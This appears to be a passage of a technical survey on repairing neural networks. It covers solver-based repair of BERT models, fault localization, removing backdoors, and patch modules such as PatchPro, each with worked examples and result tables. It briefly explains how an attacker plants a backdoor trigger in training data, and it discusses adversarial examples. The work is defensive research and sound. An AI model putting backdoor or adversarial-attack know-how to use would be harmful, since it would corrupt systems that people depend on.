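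WARP approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, even though the layer feeds into a ReLU or a tanh. It then solves a *quadratic program*, which minimizes the sum of the squared changes under linear constraints. The correct label must lead by at least 1.0 on each repair text and by at least 0.3 on each text in the remain set, a list of texts the network already classifies correctly. Because the approximation is only accurate for small changes, WARP recomputes it after each solution and repeats until all the repair texts pass on the actual network, which took four to six rounds. If the layer has too little influence on the scores, WARP first fine-tunes it briefly.

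The patched models classified every repair text correctly, as the stopping rule requires. The guarantee for the remain set is weaker because it holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. For BERT on movie reviews, 14 of 800 remain texts fell slightly short of the margin, but all kept the right label.

Hsu and colleagues also varied the size of the remain set. These are their results for DistilBERT on the same task, with 108 repair texts:

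| Remain texts | Ordinary texts still correct | Accuracy on unseen attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

The high accuracy on attacked texts in the top row comes from the network reversing its answers. The task has only two labels, and the repaired network is right on only 0.8% of ordinary texts. Before the repair it was right on 20.9% of attacked texts, so reversing every answer would give 79.1%, almost exactly the figure in the table. Reversal doesn't explain the result with 2,400 remain texts, where the gain from 20.9% to 64.3% is mostly real. Fine-tuning all the layers also corrected every repair text but reached only 50.2% on unseen attacks, with 93.6% of ordinary texts still correct.

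The network had classified all the ordinary texts in this test correctly just before the repair, so with 800 remain texts, 8.6% of its answers went from right to wrong. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, 16.2% of DistilBERT's correct answers became wrong, and its accuracy on attacked texts rose only from 37.7% to 44.1%.

WARP also calculates a radius around each repaired text within which the label provably cannot change. The radius applies to the list of numbers that enters the repaired layer, and nobody can convert it into a number of replaced words. It is also very small. For DistilBERT, the unseen attacked movie reviews typically lay about 37 times the radius away from the nearest repaired text. Random changes began to flip labels at around 25 times the radius for DistilBERT and at 250 to 400 times for BERT. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that the true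 robustness is much greater than what they proved, but random changes are a weak test, and a deliberate search might find failures much closer.

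## Patching by finding the faulty neurons

Solver-based repair usually changes a whole layer, including weights that have little to do with the failures. Another group of methods borrows from software debugging, where a programmer finds the faulty line and then rewrites it. These methods first score every neuron or weight by how much it contributes to the failures, a step called *fault localization*. They then search for better values for the highest-scoring ones and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

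Most of these methods search by trial and error, testing candidate weights on sample inputs. They therefore work with any activation function and any measurable goal, but they prove nothing about the result. Ma and colleagues add that these methods cannot repair a whole region and need plenty of data to tell faulty neurons from healthy ones.

### Locating faults with gradients and activations

Arachne scores each weight on two measures. *Gradient loss* is the rate at which the loss on the failing inputs changes with the weight. *Forward impact* measures the weight's influence on the network's output as its share of the next neuron's input multiplied by that neuron's effect on the output scores. A weight can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so Arachne keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both. The later version of Arachne divides each measure's value on failing inputs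 by its value on correct inputs, which favors weights that matter mainly for the failures.

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) tested the first version, which changed only the last layer, on deliberately undertrained networks. This version corrected a single misclassified picture in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the data set, whereas changing randomly chosen weights from the same layer never worked. For groups of five similar failures, it selected only about five weights on average. One such patch, for cats that a CIFAR-10 network labeled "dog", reduced this error by 21% on test pictures but made the network misclassify more dogs.

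A localization rule that suits one architecture may fail on another. In *RepTran*, Arachne corrected only 17.1% of the targeted errors of a vision transformer, while the RepTran method corrected 74.7%. RepTran multiplies Arachne's two measures by a score for the neuron each weight connects to. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active on the failures and its activity varies differently on failing and correct inputs. The targeted errors were ordinary misclassifications rather than attacks, and each test had only 8 to 42 misclassified images.

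Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, look at which neurons are on. A decision tree learns the on/off pattern that most correctly classified inputs of a class share, and any neuron that breaks the pattern on a failing input is a suspect. In their small example, inputs of class 0 normally leave a certain neuron off. For a failing input, its two incoming values are 2.5 and 2.75, with weights 2 and −1.5, so it receives

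$$2 \times 2.5 - 1.5 \times 2.75 = 0.875$$

and switches on. A constraint solver changes the second weight to −1.9. The neuron now receives −0.225 and stays off, and the network gives the right label. NNrepair computes a separate repair for each class and then combines them. It can also skip the patterns and solve for a few last-layer weights directly.

### Causal effects and Shapley values

Much of the work on locating faulty neurons concerns *backdoors*. To create one, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to some training pictures and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained network works normally except on pictures with the trigger, to which it assigns the attacker's label.

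Suppose two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, determine the score of that label:

$$y = 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 2).$$

On a clean picture $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $y = 0$. The trigger raises both neurons to 2, and $y$ becomes 10. Three ways of dividing the blame give different answers:

| Method of scoring | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the clean picture | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the triggered picture | 5 | 5 |
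| Causal effect of setting the neuron to 2 on the clean picture | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. The ReLU is off on the clean picture, so neither neuron seems to matter there. On the triggered picture, the two neurons seem equally important.

CARE, the method of Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, measures the effect of an intervention. It sets a neuron $h$ to a fixed value $\beta$, runs many inputs through the network, and averages the unwanted output:

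$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(h = \beta)].$$

With $\beta = 2$, changing $h_1$ alone raises $y$ to 5, while changing $h_2$ alone leaves it at 0. CARE would therefore choose $h_1$, but the ranking depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, changing either neuron would have no effect on $y$.

A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, is a neuron's average contribution over every order in which the neurons could change. If $h_1$ changes first, it adds 5 and $h_2$ then adds another 5. If $h_2$ changes first, it adds nothing and $h_1$ adds all 10. The averages are 7.5 for $h_1$ and 2.5 for $h_2$, so the method attributes part of the effect to $h_2$ as well. A real network has far too many possible orders for an exact calculation. Deep SHAP, a common approximation, replaces each nonlinear unit with a straight line between its normal and its triggered output, which here gives about 6.7 and 3.3.

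*VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a verifier's linear bounds to calculate how important each neuron is to the repair. It reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, with an average performance loss of 0.9%. It also repaired all 36 networks in a test of safety properties, with 99.87% generalization. According to Ma and colleagues, VeRe locates faults more precisely when data is scarce, but it still needs additional clean data for the repair. VeRe uses the verifier's bounds only to choose neurons, so it offers no guarantee for the repaired network.

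### CARE from start to finish

CARE first checks whether the network violates the desired property. If it does, CARE calculates the causal effect of every hidden neuron and selects the top 10%. It then adjusts their weights by *particle swarm optimization*, which moves a group of candidate solutions through the space of possible weights. CARE uses 20 candidates. Each has a position $w$, which is a full set of values for the selected weights, and a velocity $v$:

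$$v \leftarrow 0.8\,v + r_1(p - w) + r_2(g - w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + v.$$

Here $p$ is the best position this candidate has found, $g$ is the best that any candidate has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. Each candidate keeps some of its old direction while turning toward $p$ and $g$. Sun, Sun and colleagues start every candidate at the original weights with zero velocity. With exactly that start, no candidate would ever move, because $p$ and $g$ would both equal its current position, so the program presumably adds some variation.

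The best position is the one with the lowest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,(1 - \text{accuracy}),$$

where $U$ is the rate of unwanted behavior, for instance the share of triggered pictures that get the attacker's label. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a network with a 98% attack success rate and 97% accuracy scores 0.79. A patch that removes the backdoor but lowers accuracy to 87% scores 0.026, which looks like an excellent repair. CARE therefore makes a separate check at the end and rejects any patch that costs more than three points of accuracy. The search stops when the property holds, after ten rounds without improvement, or after 100 rounds.

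Sun, Sun and colleagues removed backdoors from three convolutional networks that classify traffic signs, handwritten digits and clothing. The attack success rate fell from over 98% to under 1%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, and it rose by 0.6 for the clothing network. These figures are optimistic because the search measured $U$ on the same test pictures that supplied the final result. The final test also used CARE's reconstruction of the unknown trigger instead of the attacker's original.

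For safety properties, they repaired three ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and tested each on 10,000 inputs that had violated its property. The worst repaired network still violated its property on 65 of these inputs (0.65%). None of the three violated its property on 10,000 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. PRDNN, the solver-based method, was slightly worse at fixing the violations but disturbed other behavior less.

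To find out how much localization contributed, Sun, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on neurons chosen in other ways. The table averages the reduction in unwanted behavior over the three networks of each kind:

| Weights that the search could change | Backdoors | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by causal effect (CARE) | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Same number of neurons, by gradient | 27.4% | 35.7% |
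| Same number of neurons, at random | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| All weights, with the same time limit | 36.2% | 74.2% |

Gradients were unreliable. On the safety tasks, they led to a 92.5% reduction for one network but only 0.04% for another. Searching all the weights did worse than CARE because the swarm could not converge in the available time.

### The Shapley-guided method

SHARPEN, the method of Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, narrows the search in stages. For a backdoor, it takes a triggered picture and calculates Deep SHAP values in both the attacked network and a clean version from before the attack. The score of neuron $j$ is the size of the difference:

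$$C(j) = |S_{\text{attacked}}(j) - S_{\text{clean}}(j)|.$$

SHARPEN averages these scores over each layer and selects the top-scoring neurons from the layers with the highest averages. In a convolutional layer, it then traces a suspicious activation back to individual weights. In one illustration, a weight of 0.73 is multiplied by an input of 1.62, contributing about 1.18 to the activation. If this is among the largest contributions, the weight becomes a candidate for repair.

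The need for a clean version limits the method's practical value, because an operator who had one could use it instead of the attacked network. A network that is merely vulnerable to adversarial examples has no clean version, because nobody tampered with it.

SHARPEN repairs the network with CMA-ES, a *derivative-free* optimizer, which needs only a score for each candidate and no gradients. CMA-ES draws random changes to the selected weights from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and shifts the distribution toward the best. It also learns which weights should change together. Changes rank higher if they reduce the failures, preserve accuracy, keep activations on failing inputs close to those on normal ones, and are small.

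Particle swarm is also derivative-free, as is *differential evolution*, which RepTran and the later version of Arachne use. Differential evolution builds a new candidate from three existing ones, $x_1 + F(x_2 - x_3)$, where $F$ sets the step size, and keeps it if it performs at least as well as the candidate it would replace. NNrepair's constraint solver is more exact, because a last-layer solution for one class is guaranteed to correct every input used to compute it. But Usman and colleagues typically used only five failing and five correct inputs per class for such repairs, because the solver often found no solution with more.

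The choice of optimizer seems to matter less than the choice of neurons. When Sun, Chen and colleagues repaired unfair predictions using another derivative-free optimizer instead of CMA-ES, the average reduction in unfairness rose from 78% to 87%, but accuracy fell somewhat more. They tested this only on small networks for tabular data.

Finding the faulty neurons can also take up most of the computing time. CARE took about 11 hours to repair VGG16, a large image network, and spent more than nine of those hours finding the neurons. SHARPEN repaired the same network in about three minutes. On two smaller networks, CARE found the neurons in under a minute.

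SHARPEN reduced the success of backdoor attacks by 98.7% on average for a VGG13 network and by over 99.9% for a ResNet18. It worked less well on VGG16, where the average reduction was 92% and the repair for one of the three attacks lowered accuracy by 11.3%.

### Why backdoors are easier to patch

The clearest comparison between backdoors and adversarial examples comes from NNrepair. Usman and colleagues applied it to both, using FGSM at radius 0.05 for the adversarial examples. These are their best results on test pictures:

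| Network and failure | Accuracy gained on such inputs | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, backdoor | 45.6 points | 3.1 points |
| MNIST, adversarial examples | 10.4 points | 3.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 3.8 points | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial examples | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

On MNIST, the repair corrected about half of the backdoor errors but only a seventh of the adversarial ones, for the same drawdown.

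A likely explanation is that a backdoor has a single cause. Every triggered picture contains the same pattern and must receive the same label, so training can build one detector for the pattern and connect it to that label. Weakening a few neurons then disables the trigger on every picture. Adversarial examples have no fixed pattern, because the attacker computes a new one for each picture by adding up small effects across thousands of pixels and many weights. If a patch blocks one route to a wrong label, the attacker can often find another.

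Adversarial failures can also be hard to locate. In another small example from Usman and colleagues, a slightly altered input gets the wrong label even though it turns on exactly the same hidden neurons as the original. Comparing activation patterns therefore doesn't identify any faulty neurons, and only a change to the last layer can correct the label.

None of these studies measured how many neurons an adversarial failure involves, so the explanation rests on how well the repairs worked. The evidence from SHARPEN is mixed. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran several localization methods on the same two architectures, including AI-Lancet, which reverses the signs of suspect neurons, IR, which retrains influential neurons by gradient descent, and INNER, which finds suspects with interpretability probes. The table gives the reduction in attack success, averaged over three kinds of backdoor:

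| Method | VGG13, backdoors | VGG13, FGSM | ResNet18, backdoors | ResNet18, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 97.9% | 90.1% | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| AI-Lancet | 97.4% | 59.5% | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| IR | 97.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| INNER | 90.4% | 72.2% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| SHARPEN | 98.7% | 95.0% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Adversarial repair did worse in seven of the ten comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Localization mattered as much for FGSM as for backdoors. On VGG13, changing SHARPEN's top-ranked neurons reduced FGSM success by 95%, while changing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.5%. If adversarial failures were spread evenly over the network, the choice of neurons should have made much less difference.

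This FGSM test was unusually easy, though. All the adversarial examples targeted one label, "airplane" for CIFAR-10, and an attack counted as successful only if the network gave that label. A repaired network that called an altered cat a "dog" would therefore pass. The shared target makes the task resemble removing a backdoor, since it is enough to suppress whatever leads the network to answer "airplane". Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested the repaired network on examples made against the original one, so their results do not show whether a new attack on the repaired network would fail.

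Backdoors can also be hard to locate. *BDefects4NN* (2024) provides 1,654 networks with backdoors and labels the infected neurons in each, so researchers can check whether a localization method finds the right ones. Six localization methods and two repair methods had limited success on these networks. CARE almost eliminated backdoors in its original tests, but in the SHARPEN study it reduced their success by less than 2% on the VGG16 network. Network size and repair method can evidently matter as much as the kind of failure.

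A successful backdoor repair can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (2024), which introduces INNER, reports that repair methods have been found to weaken adversarial robustness while fixing other defects. An operator who patches a backdoor should therefore measure robust accuracy before and after the repair.

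## Patching by adding small correction networks

Like REASSURE, PatchPro adds modules without changing the original network, but it builds each module for a whole ball instead of a single linear region. Chi and colleagues called the method AdvRepair in the first version of their paper. PatchPro handles MNIST balls in which all 784 pixels can change by 0.05 or more, whereas ProRepair's proofs for whole digits were limited to a radius of 0.001.

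### The network, the patches and the indicator

PatchPro starts from a list of original inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with a known adversarial example within radius $r$. For each one it trains a *patch module* $P_i$, a small fully connected network that outputs one number per label. An *indicator* checks which of the balls $B(x_i, r)$ contain the current input and switches on the corresponding patches. For an input in at least one of these balls, the repaired network computes

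$$F(x) = N(x) + \sum_{i:\, x \in B(x_i, r)} P_i(x).$$

Suppose the original network gives an altered panda photograph a panda score of 2.0 and a gibbon score of 2.6. If the patch for that panda outputs +0.5 and −0.4, the sums are 2.5 and 2.2, so the label changes from "gibbon" to "panda".

The indicator compares the input with each stored original, value by value, and checks that no difference exceeds $r$. This requires no learning, but the deployed system has to contain the original pictures, which could rule out the method if they are private medical images.

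The patches are small only compared with large networks. The smaller of the two patch sizes that Chi and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 64, 64 and 16 units, or 55,610 weights and biases for MNIST. The smallest MNIST network they repaired has 48,862. Repairing 1,000 failures of that network adds about 56 million weights and biases, more than a thousand times its original size. An input inside a repaired ball normally activates just one patch, so computing time increases much less than storage.

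The guarantee can fail where two balls overlap. PatchPro trains each patch with the original network and without the other patches, but the indicator switches on both patches in the overlap. Suppose "panda" leads by 5 at some point there and each patch reduces that lead by 3. With either patch alone, "panda" still leads by 2, but with both it trails by 1.

Two balls of radius $r$ overlap only if their centers differ by at most $2r$ in every value. At the MNIST radius of 0.3, this limit is 0.6. Yang and colleagues found that training digits of different classes are always farther apart than that, so balls around training digits with different labels don't overlap. Two near-identical digits of the same class could still cause the problem, but an operator can check for such pairs before the repair.

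### From a verifier's bound to a loss

PatchPro trains a patch by minimizing a loss that falls as the ball becomes safer and reaches zero when the ball is provably safe. It computes this loss with DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds.

Let $\ell_0$ be the right label for the ball around $x_i$. For every wrong label $\ell$, DeepPoly finds a weighted sum of the input values,

$$u_\ell(x) = \beta_\ell + \sum_d \alpha_{\ell,d}\, x_d,$$

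that is never smaller than that label's lead over the right one anywhere in the ball. Each pixel $d$ has its own coefficient $\alpha_{\ell,d}$, and $\beta_\ell$ is a constant. The next step is to find the largest value of $u_\ell$ in the ball. Each pixel can move independently between $x_{i,d} - r$ and $x_{i,d} + r$, so a pixel with a positive coefficient contributes most at the top of its range and one with a negative coefficient at the bottom. Each pixel adds $r$ times the size of its coefficient to the value at the center:

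$$\max_{x \in B(x_i,r)} u_\ell(x) = u_\ell(x_i) + r\sum_d |\alpha_{\ell,d}|.$$

For an MNIST digit, PatchPro can find the worst corner of the box from the signs of 784 coefficients, without listing the corners.

The loss adds up these maxima over all wrong labels and counts negative ones as zero:

$$\mathcal{L}^* = \sum_{\ell \ne \ell_0} \max\Big(u_\ell(x_i) + r\sum_d |\alpha_{\ell,d}|,\; 0\Big).$$

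If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is zero, no wrong label can score higher than the right one anywhere in the ball. A bound of exactly zero still allows a tie, so a complete proof needs every bound to be negative. A positive loss may only mean that the bound is loose.

The coefficients are computed from the patch's weights by ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can adjust those weights to lower the loss while the original network's weights stay fixed. Certified training also minimizes a verifier's bound, but it has to do so for the whole training set with one set of weights, whereas each patch has to satisfy the bound for only one ball.

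### The bound for two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs and the original panda is at (0.5, 0.5), with a radius of 0.1. Each input can then lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has one ReLU, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$, and the gibbon score minus the panda score is

$$x_1 - 2h - x_2 - 0.05.$$

This value is −0.05 at the center, so the label is "panda". It reaches its maximum over the ball, +0.05, at (0.5, 0.4), so that point is an adversarial example.

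Inside the ball, the ReLU's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. Because $h$ has a negative sign in the formula, an upper bound on the lead requires a lower bound on $h$. DeepPoly uses a line with slope 0 or 1 for this. With slope 0 the bound is $h \ge 0$, and the gibbon's lead is at most

$$x_1 - x_2 - 0.05.$$

The coefficients are therefore $\alpha = (1, -1)$, and $\beta = -0.05$. The maximum over the ball is

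$$0.5 - 0.5 - 0.05 + 0.1 \times (1 + 1) = 0.15.$$

Slope 1 gives the same maximum. The true worst lead is 0.05, so the bound is too high by 0.10. With slope 0, the maximum is at (0.6, 0.4), but the network classifies that point correctly because the ReLU is on and lowers the gibbon's lead to −0.05.

The simplest patch subtracts a constant $b$ from the gibbon score. The loss is then $0.15 - b$, and gradient descent increases $b$ until it reaches 0.15. A slightly larger $b$ makes the whole ball provably safe.

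A constant patch would work for any ball. Every input in the ball should get the same label, and DeepPoly always gives some finite bound on each wrong label's lead. Adding a constant larger than all those bounds to the right label's score is therefore enough to prove the ball safe, however loose the bounds are. A program could give the same guarantee without any training by returning "panda" whenever the input is within $r$ of a stored panda image.

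PatchPro can prove safety at radii where methods that change shared weights fail, because its indicator separates the repaired balls from all other inputs. The proof does not show that the patches generalize to other images.

### Splitting hard regions

Training may fail to bring the loss to zero in the available time. PatchPro then cuts the ball into smaller boxes to tighten the bounds, much as ProRepair does. In the first version of the paper, Chi and colleagues used these settings:

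1. Train each unfinished patch for up to ten epochs. In each epoch, compute the loss on every box assigned to the patch, add the losses up and take one gradient step.
2. If the total is zero, the patch is finished.
3. Otherwise, take the boxes with the largest positive losses, up to 800 of them, and cut each in half. Make the cut along the input value for which the slope of the loss times the width of the box is largest.
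4. Return to step 1 with the same patch and the new list of boxes. Stop after 25 rounds, even if some patches are unfinished.

In the two-input example, suppose training has increased $b$ only to 0.06. The true worst lead is then −0.01, so the ball is already safe, but the bound is still 0.09. The box is equally wide in both directions, and the slopes are 1 and −1, so the rule gives a cut at $x_1 = 0.5$. In the left half, the ReLU is always off, and the gibbon's lead is exactly $x_1 - x_2 - 0.11$. In the right half, it is always on, and the lead is exactly $1 - x_1 - x_2 - 0.11$. Both have a maximum of −0.01, so the proof succeeds without further training.

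Splitting is less effective for images. With these settings, a patch can have about 12,000 boxes in its last round. If PatchPro split all the boxes evenly, it could halve the ranges of only 13 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. For most pixels, training has to compensate for the loose bounds.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so the same number of boxes can divide every input's range into about six parts. Chi and colleagues changed the algorithm slightly to enforce a safety rule instead of local robustness. They applied it to 35 of these networks and report a provable repair in every case.

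If PatchPro runs out of rounds, it returns the network without a complete proof. This happened on the small MNIST network at radius 0.3. The repaired network labeled only 94% of the 50 failures correctly, so at least three balls were unproved. A constant patch would have been enough for each of them, so the failure came from the training procedure and its limits. An operator should therefore check the proof status of every ball.

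### What determines the running time

In every epoch, the verifier runs on the original network and the patch for each of the patch's boxes. Total time therefore depends on the number of failures, how many epochs and boxes each failure needs, and the size of the network the verifier processes. The table gives the times in seconds that Chi and colleagues measured on a single graphics card. They used a different version of the method for VGG19, a large convolutional network.

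| Failures | Small MNIST network, radius 0.05 | Small MNIST network, radius 0.3 | VGG19 on CIFAR-10, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 19 | 239 |
| 100 | 25 | 52 | 472 |
| 200 | 61 | 116 | 963 |
| 500 | 237 | 256 | 2,517 |
| 1,000 | 757 | 936 | 5,442 |

The radius had only a modest effect on the total time to repair 1,000 failures. On the small network, a radius six times as large increased the time by 24%. On a convolutional MNIST network, repair was faster with a radius of 0.1 than with 0.05.

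On MNIST at the smaller radius, the time per failure rose from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds as the repair set grew. The algorithm trains each patch separately, so this increase may come from how the program handles many patches at once. On VGG19, the time per failure stayed close to five seconds because that version does not stop early when a patch succeeds.

Because each patch is trained separately, an operator who later discovers new failures can train a patch for each one and keep the old patches, provided the new balls don't overlap with the old. PRDNN and APRNN would have to solve for the shared weights again.

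### The version for large networks

Running DeepPoly through every layer of VGG19 or ResNet-18 takes a lot of memory, and the bounds get looser at each layer. For such networks, Chi and colleagues therefore start the verifier at the penultimate layer. By then the network has reduced the image to a list of features, usually 512 for ResNet-18, compared with 3,072 pixel values for a CIFAR-10 image. Only the final weighted sums remain after that layer, so the verifier only has to bound the ReLUs in the patch.

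A patch that takes features as its input needs a box of features instead of a box of pixels. PatchPro attacks the original picture repeatedly within the radius, computes the features of the resulting pictures, and finds the smallest box that contains them all. It then trains the patch to score the right label highest throughout that box.

This step loses the guarantee for the ball. Suppose the sampled attacks give one feature values between 0.2 and 0.9. Another picture in the same ball might give it a value of 1.1, which is outside the box. The indicator compares pixels, so it would still switch on the right patch for that picture, but no proof covers the result. When a repair of this kind counts as verified, the proof covers only the box of features, not the ball of pictures.

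Chi and colleagues decided against using a verifier to compute a box that is certain to contain every possible feature value. A precise calculation would take too long, and a quick one would give a much larger box, which would be harder to prove safe.

They also changed the loss, since reaching zero would no longer prove anything about the ball. The new loss omits the step that counts negative bounds as zero:

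$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell \ne \ell_0} u_\ell(x),$$

where $x$ now stands for the features and each $u_\ell$ is a weighted sum of them.

Training can keep lowering this loss after the right label is safely ahead, and it always runs for the full number of rounds. The wider lead should protect many pictures whose features fall slightly outside the box. However, because the loss is a plain sum, a large lead over one wrong label can offset a small deficit against another. If the bounds are −5 for "gibbon" and +1 for "dog", the new loss is −4, while the original loss would be 1 and still penalize the deficit against "dog".

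Two balls with different correct labels can have overlapping feature boxes without conflict, because each ball has its own patch and the indicator selects between them by comparing pixels. In a method that changes shared weights, the same overlap would impose contradictory requirements on those weights.

### Inputs outside every repaired ball

Almost every picture a deployed network receives is outside all the repaired balls. If the indicator switched off every patch for those pictures, the network would handle them as it did before the repair, with or without an attack. PatchPro uses a *patch allocation* rule to choose existing patches for these pictures, in the hope that they will help there too.

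In the first version, the rule considers only patches whose ball has the label that the original network gives the new picture $x'$. From these it selects the ten with the highest *cosine similarity* between two lists of scores. If the original network gives label $k$ the score $s_k$ on the new picture and $t_k$ on the repaired one, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k t_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k t_k^2}}.$$

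Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of two lists match. Suppose the new picture has scores of 4 for panda, 3 for gibbon and 0 for dog. A repaired panda with scores (8, 6, 0) has a similarity of 1, while one with scores (4, 0, 3) has a similarity of 0.64. The rule therefore prefers patches from pandas that also resembled gibbons. Chi and colleagues considered matching only the second-highest label, but an attacker may be able to change the same picture's label to any of several wrong ones, and the full list of scores accounts for all of them.

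For large networks, the first version also used the distance between the two pictures' features. According to the text, a patch should suit the new picture if the similarity is high and the distance is small. But the formula multiplies similarity by distance and selects the largest results, so it picks the more distant of two equally similar pictures. Checking the formula against the code would help anyone reimplementing that version.

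The published version uses a simpler rule that switches on every patch whose ball has the label the original network predicts for $x'$. With 1,000 failures spread evenly over ten classes, about 100 patches are active at once, compared with ten in the first version. Their outputs are added without averaging, so the total correction can be much larger than that of any single patch.

All of these patches learned to raise the same label in their own balls. If they have a similar effect elsewhere, their sum strengthens the original network's prediction. This would explain why Chi and colleagues measured a drawdown of 0.0 points in all their image tests. It also means that the patches are unlikely to correct an ordinary mistake, because if the original network labels an unaltered ship "cat", the rule switches on cat patches.

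Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction can lead to the wrong patches. For adversarial examples, they suggest first using a separate detector to identify the attack and recover the right label. The detector can also make mistakes, and the proofs do not cover it. Chi and colleagues treat wrong predictions with other causes, such as biased training data, as outside the method's scope.

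Both versions fix the allocation before any attack begins. Once the rule has chosen a set of patches $\tau(x')$ for an unaltered picture, every altered copy within the radius uses the same set:

$$F(x) = N(x) + \sum_{j \in \tau(x')} P_j(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in B(x', r).$$

The rule thus requires the system to match an attacked picture to its unaltered original, but in normal use the system would receive only the attacked picture.

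### How large and how many patches

Chi and colleagues tested whether larger patches work better, and whether several balls can share a patch. The large patches had hidden layers of 256, 256 and 64 units, which gave them about five times as many weights as the small ones for MNIST. In the shared design, all balls with the same label used one patch, so ten patches could cover all ten digits.

The table gives the defense generalization success rate, the share of test images whose label stays the same under attack, for the small MNIST network at radius 0.3. The allocation was fixed in advance, and each attack in AutoAttack ran for at most ten steps.

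| Failures | Small patch per ball | Large patch per ball | Small patch per label | Large patch per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.4% | 79.9% | 44.6% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| 200 | 90.8% | 91.2% | 85.9% | 85.9% |

Patch size made almost no difference, except that the large patches did worse with 50 failures and one patch per ball. This fits the fact that even a constant can repair a ball. An operator can start with small patches and save most of the storage.

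Sharing patches reduced the rate on unseen pictures, especially when there were few failures. It did not noticeably weaken the repaired balls. With 50 failures, AutoAttack found no adversarial example in 92% of the balls under each of the four designs. Chi and colleagues suggest that separate patches do better on unseen pictures because each one is more specialized. The allocation rule may also contribute, since it can add up several separate patches for a new picture but has only one shared patch per label.

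The disadvantage of sharing mostly disappeared with more failures. With 1,000 failures, the small network reached 96.6% with separate small patches and 94.2% with shared ones, which required a hundredth as many patches. On the convolutional network at the same radius, all four designs reached 98.3%, even with 50 failures. These results come from MNIST, so they don't show whether sharing would work as well on photographs.

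### Related designs for noisy pictures

Other methods also add networks but target natural corruptions such as blur or fog. *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps the pretrained network fixed and adds a small patch network that corrects the feature maps of a faulty stage, a group of layers whose output is distorted by noise. A *neural architecture search*, which automatically compares many designs, chooses the patch's structure using unlabeled images from the place where the network is deployed. In tests with 15 types of natural noise, Fang and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods and much lower deployment overhead.

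*DeepPatch*, a method presented at the DeepTest workshop, adds a second classifier and an *arbiter* that classifies each picture as clean or corrupted. Clean pictures go to the original network and corrupted ones to the second classifier. DeepPatch did better than three other methods in most tests across 15 kinds of corruption and four networks. Accuracy on clean pictures depends on the arbiter, because any it misclassifies as corrupted go to the wrong network.

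Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a different method with the same name in *DeepPatch*. They report that it substantially improved robustness while retaining the clean accuracy of every pretrained network they tested.

PatchNAS and the workshop method don't need a stored picture for every failure. Fog affects many pictures in similar ways, so one correction can work for new pictures. However, an attacker can choose a change that makes both the arbiter and the classifier behind it err, and good results on natural noise do not rule this out. An attacker can't make PatchPro's indicator err this way inside a repaired ball, because every picture within the radius passes its comparison.

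## Patching by correcting internal features at run time

PatchPro adds its corrections to a network's final scores. Two methods published in 2025 act earlier, on the features a picture produces inside the network, and leave every weight unchanged. DefEnSyn runs a short program on the features just before the last layer. DeepProv shifts selected units toward the values they usually have on unaltered pictures. Neither method comes with a proof of robustness, so all the evidence for them comes from testing them against attacks.

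### Repair programs

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, divide a network into an encoder and a classifier. In their experiments, the classifier is the last layer and the encoder is everything before it. The encoder turns a picture into a list of 256 to 512 features, and DefEnSyn inserts a repair program of up to ten instructions between the two parts. Each instruction overwrites one feature with a constant, with another feature, or with the sum, difference, product, quotient, minimum or maximum of two such values. DefEnSyn found this program for a CIFAR-10 network:

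$$v_3 = v_{100} + 3.267, \qquad v_{136} = v_2 / v_{51}, \qquad v_{121} = -3.761.$$

Suppose features 100, 2 and 51 of some picture are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. The program sets feature 3 to 1.267 and feature 136 to 3. It sets feature 121 to −3.761 whatever the picture shows. All the other features stay the same, and the last layer computes the scores as usual.

Overwriting features can help because an attack changes some of them much more than others, and many of them carry nearly the same information. In one CIFAR-10 network, the Square Attack changed feature 4 much more than feature 8, although the two have a strong negative correlation on unaltered pictures. Suppose feature 4 is normally about −2 times feature 8. On an unaltered picture they might be −1 and 0.5, and after an attack +1 and 0.45. The instruction $v_4 = -2 \times v_8$ would then bring feature 4 back to −0.9.

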